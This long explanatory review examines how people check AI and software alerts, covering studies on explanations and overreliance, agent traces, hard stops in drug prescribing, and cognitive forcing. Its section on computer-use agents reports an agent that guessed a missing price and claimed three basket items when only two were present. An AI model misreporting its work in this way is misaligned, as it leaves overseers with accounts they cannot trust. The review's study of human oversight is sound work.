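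A similar pattern appeared when medical students made diagnoses with AI advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 decisions from 257 students for *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time. Explanations increased the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and reduced it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong.

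The average effect was still positive, because the AI was usually right:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 percentage points

An explanation that simply makes people agree with the AI more often will raise average accuracy if the AI is right often enough. With these two effects, the average rises when the AI is right more than about 44 per cent of the time. A hospital that looked only at this average might therefore mistake its doctors' increased agreement with the AI for better checking.

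Many alert systems are far below that. If the same effects applied to fall alerts with a positive predictive value of 5 per cent, explanations would lower accuracy by about 4.3 points, because they would mostly lead staff to believe false alarms. The effects would probably differ, since people become harder to persuade when they see that most alerts are false. Still, a vendor's evidence that explanations improved decisions when the AI was mostly correct does not show that they will help when most alerts are wrong.

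### Explanations that people can check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer the most important evidence in favour of explanations. They argue that people choose between doing the task themselves, verifying the AI's answer and accepting it unchecked, based on how much effort each option takes and how much they gain from being right. This is close to the calculation in the previous section, except that an explanation can make checking easier.

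On this view, many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation was about as hard as doing the task. In one, people answered questions about a passage of text, and the explanation was more text to read. In another, they estimated the calories in a photograph of a meal, and the explanation listed the AI's estimates for each ingredient. To check the list, people had to estimate the calories in every ingredient and add them up, which was no easier than judging the whole meal.

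The researchers tested the idea in five studies with a total of 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the AI's answer, as in the earlier research. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve unaided, those who saw the explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. Two further studies varied how difficult the explanation was to use, and easier explanations reduced overreliance more. In the fourth study, with 114 people, overreliance fell as the bonus for a correct answer rose. The fifth, with 76 people, measured the monetary value participants placed on the explanations, which was higher when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

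These results show that overreliance isn't fixed, and that an explanation can reduce it even if nobody is forced to use it. But they come from a maze task that suits explanations unusually well. If an AI claims that a certain exit is the right one and draws its route on the map, a person can check the route by following the line with a finger, without solving the maze. If the line crosses a wall, the route is wrong, however the AI arrived at it. The walls are independent evidence because they would be in the same place if the AI had picked another exit.

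The bar charts that Spillner and colleagues showed for each student do less to help users check the AI's answer. A chart might show that unpaid tuition fees counted strongly towards dropping out and that good first-semester grades counted slightly against it. The user can confirm that the fees are unpaid and the grades good, but the chart has nothing like the maze wall to check the answer against. To find out whether unpaid fees deserve that much weight, the user would need to know what happened to many similar students. The chart can expose a wrong entry in the record or a factor that should not be used, such as race in a lending decision. If the entries are correct and the factors plausible, the chart is mostly an argument for the AI's answer, and users can only judge whether it is convincing.

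Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this contrast in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that an account of the AI's reasoning is not enough. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the form of explanation. If so, better charts will not help much with predictions such as whether a student will drop out, because the evidence needed to verify such predictions does not exist yet.

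Many AI alerts are more like mazes than predictions, because they concern something that is already true or false. A resident is either on the floor or not, and the object in a student's hand is either a gun or a bag of crisps. For such alerts, the most useful explanation may be one that directs the reviewer to the evidence. Omnilert's highlighted box shows the reviewer which part of the footage to examine, though the box itself isn't evidence. But a close-up can also draw attention away from the rest of the screen, as may have happened to the principal at Kenwood High School.

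### Checking the work of a computer-use agent

A *computer-use agent*, which operates a web browser and other software on a person's behalf, usually explains itself with a *trace*, a record of the steps it took and its reasons for them. A trace can contain evidence that people can check, such as screenshots of the pages the agent visited, but also the agent's own account of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that asks for approval before any action that can't be undone.

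In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and reviewed its work with the basic trace, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. Most of the wrong results came from one task, working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza with side dishes read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket on the screen contained only two.

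Several people had doubts that they did not follow up. One read the trace and noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but accepted the answer, saying, "but anyways, I'm just gonna trust it".

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants spotted 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked summary and 65 per cent with the specification. Each design was tested on different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to errors that were easier to spot. Participants took longest with the specification, averaging almost nine minutes per task, compared with about six and a half for each of the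 others.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a summary of the plan leaves out the details that would reveal such an error.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the basic trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

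| Result | Basic trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface saved about 40 seconds when people correctly identified a wrong answer, but improved their accuracy only slightly. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small rise in correct judgements came from two correct answers that people rejected when they used the basic trace. With the new interface, participants were more confident about the errors they missed.

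With only 12 participants, all of these estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in misplaced confidence only just excludes it. The comparison may also understate the effect the interface could have in ordinary use. Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which would have helped them equally with either trace. Some said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life.

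Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers had prepared the ticks by hand to match the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. Participants could have discovered a false tick by comparing it with the linked screenshot, but a row of ticks looks like the result of an inspection, so they had little reason to check.

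The links also did not help users find errors of omission. In the third study, every participant complained about at least one task in which the agent had not searched thoroughly enough. One said that they trusted the agent to have done a complete search, but could only check whether particular facts were right. A trace records the pages that the agent visited, so to find out whether it missed a better source, the user has to search for one, which is much of the work they wanted the agent to do.

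## What happens when the software will not let people proceed without a check?

An explanation helps only those who choose to use it. Designers can instead build the check into the task, so that people can't finish without doing something about the alert. How much they have to do varies widely. Suppose a doctor orders a drug that may interact with one the patient already takes. The hospital's software could handle this in several ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

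| Option | What the doctor must do to go ahead | What the log then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Help on request | Nothing, unless the doctor wants a drug check | Whether the doctor asked for one |
| Automatic display | Nothing, because the warning appears beside the order | The time the warning appeared |
| Soft stop | Close the warning | A click |
| Soft stop with a reason | Type a reason or pick one from a menu | The reason |
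| Hard stop with a third party | Get someone else, such as a pharmacist, to agree | The second person's agreement |

None of these log entries proves that anyone compared the warning with the patient's condition. The pharmacist's agreement is the strongest evidence, because a pharmacist can ask questions before agreeing.

Researchers define "hard stop" differently. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reserve the term for alerts that users can't get past alone. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, applies it to any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on, including a compulsory yes-or-no question about whether the prescriber is complying with the law. A doctor can tick "yes" in a second but needs another person to get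 past an alert that requires a pharmacist's agreement, so results for one kind of stop are weak evidence about the other.

### What hospital trials can show about AI alerts

Most trials of these options tested hospital or clinic software that follows fixed rules. A rule might raise an alert whenever a patient has orders for two particular drugs. The alert is usually right that both orders exist, and the doctor has to judge whether the combination is dangerous for this patient. With many AI alerts, staff also have to check whether the alert has correctly identified what it flagged. For example, staff reviewing the Kenwood alert had to decide first whether the object was a gun.

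Some of the findings should carry over to AI alerts, because people click through repeated warnings, forget interrupted tasks and look for ways around obstacles largely regardless of how the software produced the alert. Approval prompts for coding agents are soft stops, yet Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The percentages apply less well to AI alerts, because they depend on how often the alerts are right and what the users know. Exceptions are also easier to handle when a fixed rule triggers the alerts. A hospital can exempt patients who need both drugs in advance, but nobody can list all the objects that an AI system might mistake for a gun.

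### Drug checks on request

Tamblyn, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-demand versus Computer-triggered Drug Decision*, tested what happens when doctors have to request a drug check. They recruited 28 family doctors in Montreal who wrote prescriptions on handheld computers, and followed 3,449 of their patients. Half of the doctors received automatic alerts about problems such as excessive doses, allergies and drug interactions. The other half could run the same check by selecting "drug review" from a menu. To ignore an alert, doctors in either group had to choose a reason from a list.

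| Result | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing problems the software identified | 4,445 | 6,505 |
| Problems the doctors saw | 41 (0.9%) | 668 (10.3%) |
| Problems seen that led to a changed prescription | 31 (76%) | 81 (12%) |

Both groups saw so few problems mainly because the alert settings hid more than half of them. By default, the software showed only the two more serious of three levels, though doctors could limit it to the most serious or include all three. Many other problems arose when doctors weren't using the system. Excluding both kinds, the on-request doctors could have seen about 600 problems by asking, but they saw only 41 (7 per cent). The automatic group saw every problem that its settings allowed and that arose while its doctors were using the system.

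The on-request doctors changed the prescription in 76 per cent of the cases they saw, which makes this option look better than it was. A doctor who asks for a check probably suspects a problem already, so the answer often leads to a change. But doctors don't ask about mistakes they haven't noticed. Tamblyn and colleagues cite earlier research in which even doctors who were confident that they could spot relevant drug problems identified only 51 per cent of them.

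Automatic alerts led to changes for 1.2 per cent of all the problems identified, compared with 0.7 per cent for checks on request. At the end of the trial, the share of patients with a prescribing problem did not differ significantly between the groups, although fewer patients in the automatic group were taking two drugs of the same type. The comparison is rough because the trial included only 28 doctors, and those in the on-request group already used the system less before it began. In the previous year, they had written prescriptions with it at about 16 of every 100 visits, compared with 29 in the automatic group.

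The reasons the doctors gave for ignoring alerts are hard to interpret. For about three-quarters of the 585 alerts ignored in the automatic group, doctors answered that the benefit outweighed the risk, that they already knew of the interaction, or that it wasn't clinically important. They cited lack of time for only five. These answers may be true, but a hurried doctor can choose "not clinically important" just as quickly as "no time at this visit", and it looks better in the record. Because both groups had to give reasons, the trial can't show whether having to give a reason made anyone think harder.

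Many of the doctors were probably right to ignore the alerts. Most alerts would have concerned repeat prescriptions for long-term conditions, and a patient who has taken a drug safely for years can evidently tolerate it. In 97 cases, doctors answered that the software had the wrong information about the drug or the disease. Even alerts labelled most serious led to a change only 12 per cent of the time, about the same as the rest. The most common false alarm among these warned of an excessive dose of alendronate, an osteoporosis drug, because pharmacists had recorded the length of treatment incorrectly.

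### Two trials in Philadelphia

Automatic alerts at least reach people, but the Montreal doctors mostly responded by dismissing them. Two trials in Philadelphia hospitals, which overlapped in 2006 and 2007, tested whether stronger alerts would change more orders. Both concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding when taken with certain other medicines.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to receive either a commercial warning that needed no answer or a customised alert that required one. Clinicians gave the desired response, which was not reordering the drug that had triggered the alert, after 25 per cent of the alerts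 that required an answer (114 of 464) and 28 per cent of the warnings that did not (154 of 560).

The difference could easily be due to chance, and a modest benefit from requiring an answer remains possible, though there was no sign of one. Clinicians could answer without consulting anyone or learning anything new, so those who had already decided to prescribe both drugs had little reason to reconsider.

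The other trial, by the same research group, made it much harder to order warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. When clinicians in one group tried to order both drugs for a patient, they saw a message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get past it by entering one particular reason for the antibiotic, the prevention of a type of pneumonia, or by leaving the ordering system and phoning the pharmacist. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" with a "deliberately inconvenient" override. In the comparison group, pharmacists followed the hospitals' usual practice of phoning clinicians to raise concerns.

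| | Alert requiring an answer | Nearly hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Drug ordered with warfarin | Anti-inflammatory painkiller | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
| Comparison group | Passive warning | Phone call from a pharmacist |
| Desired responses | 25% | 57.2% |
| Desired responses in the comparison group | 28% | 13.5% |
| How the trial ended | No detectable benefit | Stopped early after delayed treatment in four patients |

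The two trials used different drugs and different comparison groups, so the gap between 25 and 57.2 per cent doesn't reflect only how forceful the alerts were. Still, the effect within the second trial was very large. The nearly hard stop produced the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts, compared with 20 of 148 in the comparison group.

It worked because a busy clinician who took no further action did not get the drug, whereas one who ignores a warning or a pharmacist's advice still does. Obtaining the drug required a phone call, and even a clinician who gave no thought to the interaction might have dropped the order to avoid it.

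The same reversal caused the delays. Two patients who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin did not get them on time. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Brian Strom, who led the research, thought the clinicians had probably become distracted while ordering and never made the call. Under the usual practice, the patient would have stayed on both drugs while a pharmacist tried to reach the distracted clinician. With the nearly hard stop, the patient went without a drug, and the clinician had to remember to finish the task.

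Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm. But the risk was serious enough for the university's ethics board to end the trial after about six months, and the hospitals abandoned the alert, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary by a US health agency. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wrote that the antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections. He judged that going without it was riskier for these patients than taking it with warfarin.

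The ethics board had originally worried that the stop would work so well that leaving the comparison group without it would be unethical, and it allowed the trial only if someone monitored the patients. A hospital that installed the same alert without this monitoring might have seen only the rise from 13.5 to 57.2 per cent and decided to introduce more such alerts.

### Fewer prescriptions are not the same as better checks

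The trial counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That would include both a clinician who looked up the patient's history and ordered a safer antibiotic instead, and one who meant to phone the pharmacist but forgot. The measure could also undercount desired responses in the comparison group, if some pharmacists' calls changed an order after the ten minutes had passed.

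Suppose that 100 orders trigger a stop in each of two hospitals, and that 40 of the patients in each really need both drugs. In the first hospital, clinicians check every case perfectly, so they drop the 60 unnecessary orders and keep the other 40. In the second, nobody checks anything, but the inconvenience makes clinicians abandon 60 per cent of orders at random, so they drop 36 unnecessary orders and 24 necessary ones. The rate of desired responses would be 60 per cent in both hospitals, with or without checks, because each dropped 60 orders.

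The real clinicians were presumably somewhere between these extremes. Even the word "desired" is debatable, because some patients should receive both drugs. Penn Medicine says that about 300 patients a year receive both, and that the combination is sometimes warranted, for example in patients with HIV. *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a physician's blog post about the trial, argues that doctors can prescribe the two drugs together if they monitor the patient's clotting often, which is easy in a hospital. A doctor who did this might have checked the warning carefully and acted on it sensibly, but the trial would have counted the order as a failure.

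To find out whether a stop improves verification, researchers would need to judge each order separately and report how often people dropped wrong orders and how often they dropped right ones. The same applies to required checks on AI output.

### Reviews of the wider evidence

The Philadelphia result doesn't mean that hard stops always do more harm than good. Powers and colleagues concluded from their systematic review that these alerts have an important role in hospital software, but called for more research on how to use them. According to a TechTarget article about the review, two of the studies reported that staff accepted the stops well, and one suggested this was because the stops were rare. Powers and colleagues recommend that hospitals assess possible harms carefully and involve users throughout the design. They warn that a stop is more likely to have unintended consequences if users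 haven't tested it.

One such consequence is a *workaround*, a way of getting past a stop without doing the required check. The Philadelphia alert had a fairly obvious one. A clinician who entered the exempt type of pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic could proceed without phoning anyone. The exemption was sensible because it let some patients have the drug without delay, but it also gave a clinician in a hurry a reason to enter the diagnosis even if it was false. A false entry would remain in the patient's record and could mislead the next doctor.

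People can also avoid the software. Tamblyn and colleagues note doctors' reports that the number of alerts discourages them from using electronic prescribing at all. In their trial, 22 per cent of the problems in the automatic group arose when the doctor wasn't using the system. Alerts can't be the main explanation, because the figure was higher in the group that had to request alerts. But it does show that a stop can have limited effect when people have another way to do the task.

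Reviews of computerised alerts in general appear more encouraging. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies (84 per cent). Studies with weaker designs reported improvements more often. Of the 56 studies without random assignment, most of which compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, 89 per cent reported an improvement, compared with eight of the 13 randomised trials (62 per cent).

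Prescribing can change over a year for reasons unrelated to an alert, such as winter infections, but only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies accounted for seasonal changes. Only two of the randomised trials clearly concealed which group the next participant would join, a standard precaution against steering certain people into one group. Bell and colleagues add that journals may be more likely to publish favourable results. No randomised trial in the review tested a passive alert, so we can't tell from the review's success rates how much interrupting people adds.

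The most important gap is that about 84 per cent of the studies did not report any effect on patients' health. Of the 11 that did, seven found a benefit, including fewer falls and shorter stays in intensive care. Bell and colleagues count the nearly hard stop as a success for prescribing but not for patients, which is a fair summary of the trial. If they had looked only at prescribing, as most of the studies did, they would have counted the trial as a success.

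Results also seem to depend on what the alert asks people to do. Allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies where Bell and colleagues could isolate the alerts' effect, while drug interaction alerts did so in five of ten. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of attempts to reduce unnecessary tests and treatments, found favourable results in only 12 of 28 studies of alerts. Doctors can often respond to an allergy warning by choosing another drug, but persuading them to give up a habitual test may be harder.

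### The same warning at a better moment

Facebook found that changing when and where programmers received a warning could do far more to get a response than the alert that required an answer did in Philadelphia. Its program Infer performs *static analysis*, which means looking for likely errors in code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways the company used Infer.

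At first, Infer examined the code of Facebook's whole Android app every night and produced a list of problems. The Infer team looked through the list and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost none of the programmers acted on them. The team believed that fewer than 20 per cent of the warnings were false, so a flood of false alarms can't have been the reason.

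The team then moved the warnings to *code review*, when colleagues discuss a change before it joins the main code. Infer now examined each change when a programmer submitted it and posted comments alongside the human reviewers' comments. Programmers fixed more than 70 per cent of the problems, with the same analysis and the same share of false alarms as before.

Programmers at the company offered two explanations. Someone who receives a nightly report has usually moved on to other work and has to stop and remember how the old code was meant to function, whereas during code review they are already thinking about that code. A warning during code review is also more likely to reach the right person, because it goes to whoever has just made the change. The person responsible for a problem on the nightly list might have left the company, or the problem might have nothing to do with the recipient's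 current work.

The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and more than the timing changed. During code review, Infer normally reports only problems introduced by the new change, which may be easier to fix, whereas the nightly list covered the entire app. A human reviewer can also see the comment, so ignoring it may be more embarrassing than ignoring an item on a private list. Nor does a fix prove that anyone verified the warning, because a programmer can remove a warning by rewriting a line without finding out whether the error was real. Still, the jump in the fix rate from almost zero to more than 70 per cent is too large to dismiss, and the company achieved it without making the alert any harder to ignore.

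According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), warnings that arrive after a change has been merged into the main code go into a task list. An engineer can easily have hundreds of items waiting there, and a very important one may get lost. Requiring engineers to acknowledge each item would not restore the knowledge of the code they had when they wrote it.

Timing matters in hospitals for the same reason. If a warning appears while a doctor is choosing a drug, changing the order is easy. If it comes the next morning, the doctor has to reopen the record, work out why they chose the drug and perhaps contact the ward. When people ignore an alert, designers should therefore try showing it at a better moment before they turn it into a hard stop, since better timing makes the check easier and doesn't block anyone who is right to proceed.

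### When a hard stop is justified

Some mistakes are so serious that even a well-timed warning isn't enough. Strom said a hard stop would be appropriate if a doctor prescribed isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The harm would be severe and permanent, while waiting a few days for acne treatment would do her little harm. The antibiotic in his own trial was different because some patients needed it urgently.

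As a rough guide, a hard stop does more good than harm if:

share of stops that are justified × harm prevented > share that are unjustified × harm from delay

A stop is justified here if it blocks an action that should not go ahead. If the wrong action would do ten times as much harm as a delay, a hard stop is worthwhile when more than about 9 per cent of stops are justified. If the delay would be just as harmful, more than half have to be. This calculation assumes that the stop prevents every wrong action and delays every right one, and it ignores staff time. It shows why a hard stop needs a high PPV when delays are dangerous, and why a designer has to calculate the PPV as the share of stops that are justified. In Philadelphia, the software may have been right nearly every time it reported that a clinician had ordered both drugs, but that wasn't enough to justify a stop, because some patients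 needed both.

Hard stops also have to be rare, because each one takes at least two people's time. The software in the Montreal trial identified 6,505 problems among the patients of 14 doctors in the automatic group. If every problem had required a pharmacist's agreement, each doctor would have needed about 465 phone calls during the trial. Neither the doctors nor the pharmacists could have given each call much attention, and the pharmacists might have started agreeing automatically.

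The Philadelphia alert was rare, but that did not make it safe. There were only 194 separate alerts in six months among nearly a thousand clinicians, about one for every five of them. The alert also concerned a combination that Strom considered one of very few proven to matter. The stop failed because some patients could not wait and the way to bypass it was slow and easy to forget.

A better route would not depend on the clinician's memory. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes a trial of warnings about newer drugs that prevent blood clots. Prescribers can click a button inside the warning to ask a specialist pharmacist to review the case and recommend changes. Some notifications about problems with existing prescriptions go first to the pharmacist, who decides whether to contact the prescriber. The paper describes the trial's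 design but not its results, so it doesn't show that the button improves care. But if a request were sent this way, a second person would at least know that the prescription needed attention. A hospital could also keep the blocked order visible as unfinished and pass it to another pharmacist if nobody replied in time.

Hospitals also need an emergency route for patients who can't wait for a reply. One option is to let the doctor give the drug immediately while a pharmacist reviews the order. The route has to work at night and at weekends, and it should be quick enough that nobody is tempted to enter a false diagnosis instead. If doctors use it for most orders, the stop is working like a soft stop but takes more steps, and the hospital should reconsider whether it needs the stop.

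The same conditions can help decide where AI systems should have hard stops. A coding agent's request to delete a company's main customer database is a good candidate. Such requests should be rare, the loss could be permanent, and the company can usually wait for a second engineer to check. A request to edit an ordinary file meets none of these conditions.

Requiring a check is more difficult for school gun alerts, because a few minutes' delay could lead to deaths if the gun is real. This is a reason not to make the police wait for a committee to study the footage, but it is a much weaker objection to the status check by dispatchers that the Lawyers' Committee proposes, which should take only seconds if the dispatcher can see a cancellation on a screen. A teacher who can see a gun would still need to be able to call the police without waiting for anyone to look up a camera alert.

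## Does making people reason before they accept AI advice catch more errors?

Cognitive forcing tries to make people think about a warning. A doctor can satisfy a hard stop by phoning a pharmacist, or a soft stop by clicking, without doing so. Suppose an AI system has marked a possible fracture on an X-ray. Software with a soft stop might ask the radiologist to click "I have reviewed this finding", which she can do without looking. Software with cognitive forcing might hide the mark and ask her what she sees. She can then compare her answer with the AI's, and if the two differ, at least one of them is wrong.

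Doctors used such steps before AI. They work through checklists or pause before settling on a diagnosis, because many diagnostic errors come from hasty conclusions rather than missing knowledge. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research on clinicians suggesting that these steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common biases does.

People may be just as hasty with AI advice. Buçinca and colleagues argue that weighing every recommendation is tiring, so people form a general opinion of the AI and follow or ignore its advice accordingly. Seeing the AI's answer first can also shift a person's judgement towards it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after deciding for themselves.

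### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea by showing people photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrate. Participants could catch this mistake by looking at the photograph.

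The researchers tried three ways of making people think first. In the first design, participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button. In the second, they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind. In the third, the researchers made them wait 30 seconds, claiming in a message that the AI was processing the image. Only the second design made people commit to a judgement first, since the delay just gave them time to form one and the button let them answer without seeing the AI's suggestion.

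For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person worked with two of the designs, chosen at random, and the whole study took about 15 minutes. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove:

| Result | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
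|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often with forcing as without it. But people who had no AI did far better on the same meals. Compared with having no AI, wrong advice with an immediate explanation lowered accuracy by 41 points, and forcing recovered 19 of these.

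The benefit was smaller for the complete answer, which also required the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people got the complete answer right 9 per cent of the time with forcing, compared with 3 per cent with immediate explanations and 18 per cent with no AI. By this measure, overreliance fell from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Across all meals, forcing did not detectably improve accuracy. Going by the averages in the table, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with immediate explanations and about 67 per cent with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Both groups were also less accurate than the AI, which was right on about 75 per cent of the meals.

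With effects of this size, forcing people to reason first raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. Many alert systems are wrong far more often than that, so forcing could work better for them than it did in the meal task. However, staff who already distrust the alerts may have little overreliance to reduce.

The experiment doesn't show which design is best, since the three did not differ significantly. This matters because the button resembles Montreal's on-request drug checks, where doctors asked to see only about 7 per cent of the problems available to them. A design that people seldom use can reduce overreliance simply because they see less of the AI's advice, including the good advice.

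*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, a 2023 paper, points out another limit. Cognitive forcing still comes with an explanation of the machine's own recommendation and gives no useful information about the alternatives. For example, if software recommends replacing the carrots on a plate but has failed to detect the rice, its explanation will not mention rice. Forcing may make people study that explanation more carefully, but they still have to notice the rice themselves.

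### Effort, liking and who benefits

Participants found the task about as difficult with cognitive forcing as with immediate explanations, rating it 2.84 and 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 5. They found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use these designs often and trusted the AI slightly less, but both differences could be due to chance.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people caught the most AI errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. This correlation is weak evidence that a design must be unpleasant to be effective, because catching errors may itself have lowered the ratings. Someone who notices that the AI keeps missing ingredients has a good reason to trust it less.

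A short online session also makes it easy to overlook how much time the delays would take up at work. If hospital software delayed its advice by 30 seconds for each of 100 alerts, staff would wait 50 minutes in total, whether or not they used the time to think.

The people who benefited most were those who enjoy mental effort, a trait that psychologists call *need for cognition*. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with a short questionnaire and divided the participants into two halves. In the half that scored higher, forcing reduced overreliance from 77 to 57 per cent. In the other half it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not statistically significant. (The lower-scoring half followed the wrong advice less often partly because they made more mistakes of their own.)

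The gap between the halves may be smaller than this suggests. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 29 per cent in the higher-scoring half and from 9 to 26 per cent in the lower-scoring half. Only the higher-scoring half clearly improved on the complete answer. But the researchers analysed each half separately, so their results don't establish that the benefit differed between them. Still, managers can't assume that the staff who most need help will gain the most from being made to think.

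The higher scorers also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate explanations, while the lower scorers showed no such dislike. An organisation that chose software by asking its most thoughtful staff which design they preferred might therefore reject the one that helped them most.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

Designers can also withhold part of the AI's reasoning so that people have to work out the rest. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe this as one of the main ways to build cognitive forcing into an explanation. In two experiments from 2025, with 264 and 210 participants, people did better with these partial explanations than in the baseline condition, but no better than with full explanations.

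Partial explanations called for extra thinking, but people did not do best with them. The work on mazes by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests this may be because leaving out part of an explanation can make the AI's answer harder to check. A person who sees only half of a route through a maze has to solve the other half before finding out whether the route crosses a wall. The 2025 results are a reason to try a full, checkable explanation before designing one with gaps.

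### Questions about an AI's plan

Longer AI outputs are harder to review this way, because people don't want to write their own report before reading the AI's. Ghosh and colleagues instead tested questions about the plan an AI system follows. They recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States for an online session of about an hour, with five writing tasks such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had put a flaw in three of the five plans, such as a missing essential step, and it carried over into the draft.

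Participants rated how ready the work was, then went through one of four versions of the next step:

| Group | What participants did before their final review |
|---|---|
| No question | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | Chose a step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in it |
| What if | Picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | Answered the assumption question, then the what-if question |

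They then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted flaws. People who answered the assumption questions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. This difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed", so the experiment does not clearly show that either kind of question was better than a click.

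The assumption group was also the least likely to reject sound work, although the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. People found the assumption questions less mentally demanding than the combination of both, but rated the combination most helpful. The combination did not produce significantly better feedback than any other version, which is another reason not to judge a forcing step by how useful people say it is.

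A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, reversed the four groups' accuracy ranking, putting the assumption group last. It also indicated that people gave more accurate feedback on flawed work than on sound work, whereas the unadjusted results showed the opposite. Both reversals may have happened because the analysis swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback. If so, the adjusted results would support the assumption questions, but they can't count as evidence either way until someone resolves the discrepancy.

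Interviews with 12 other people illustrate how such a question can help. One participant had skimmed the AI's draft and did not know where to start checking it. When the software asked about assumptions, this person went back to one step and realised the AI had assumed it had information that was missing from the source material. Several people went back to source documents they had barely looked at. Others found the questions a nuisance, including one who said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

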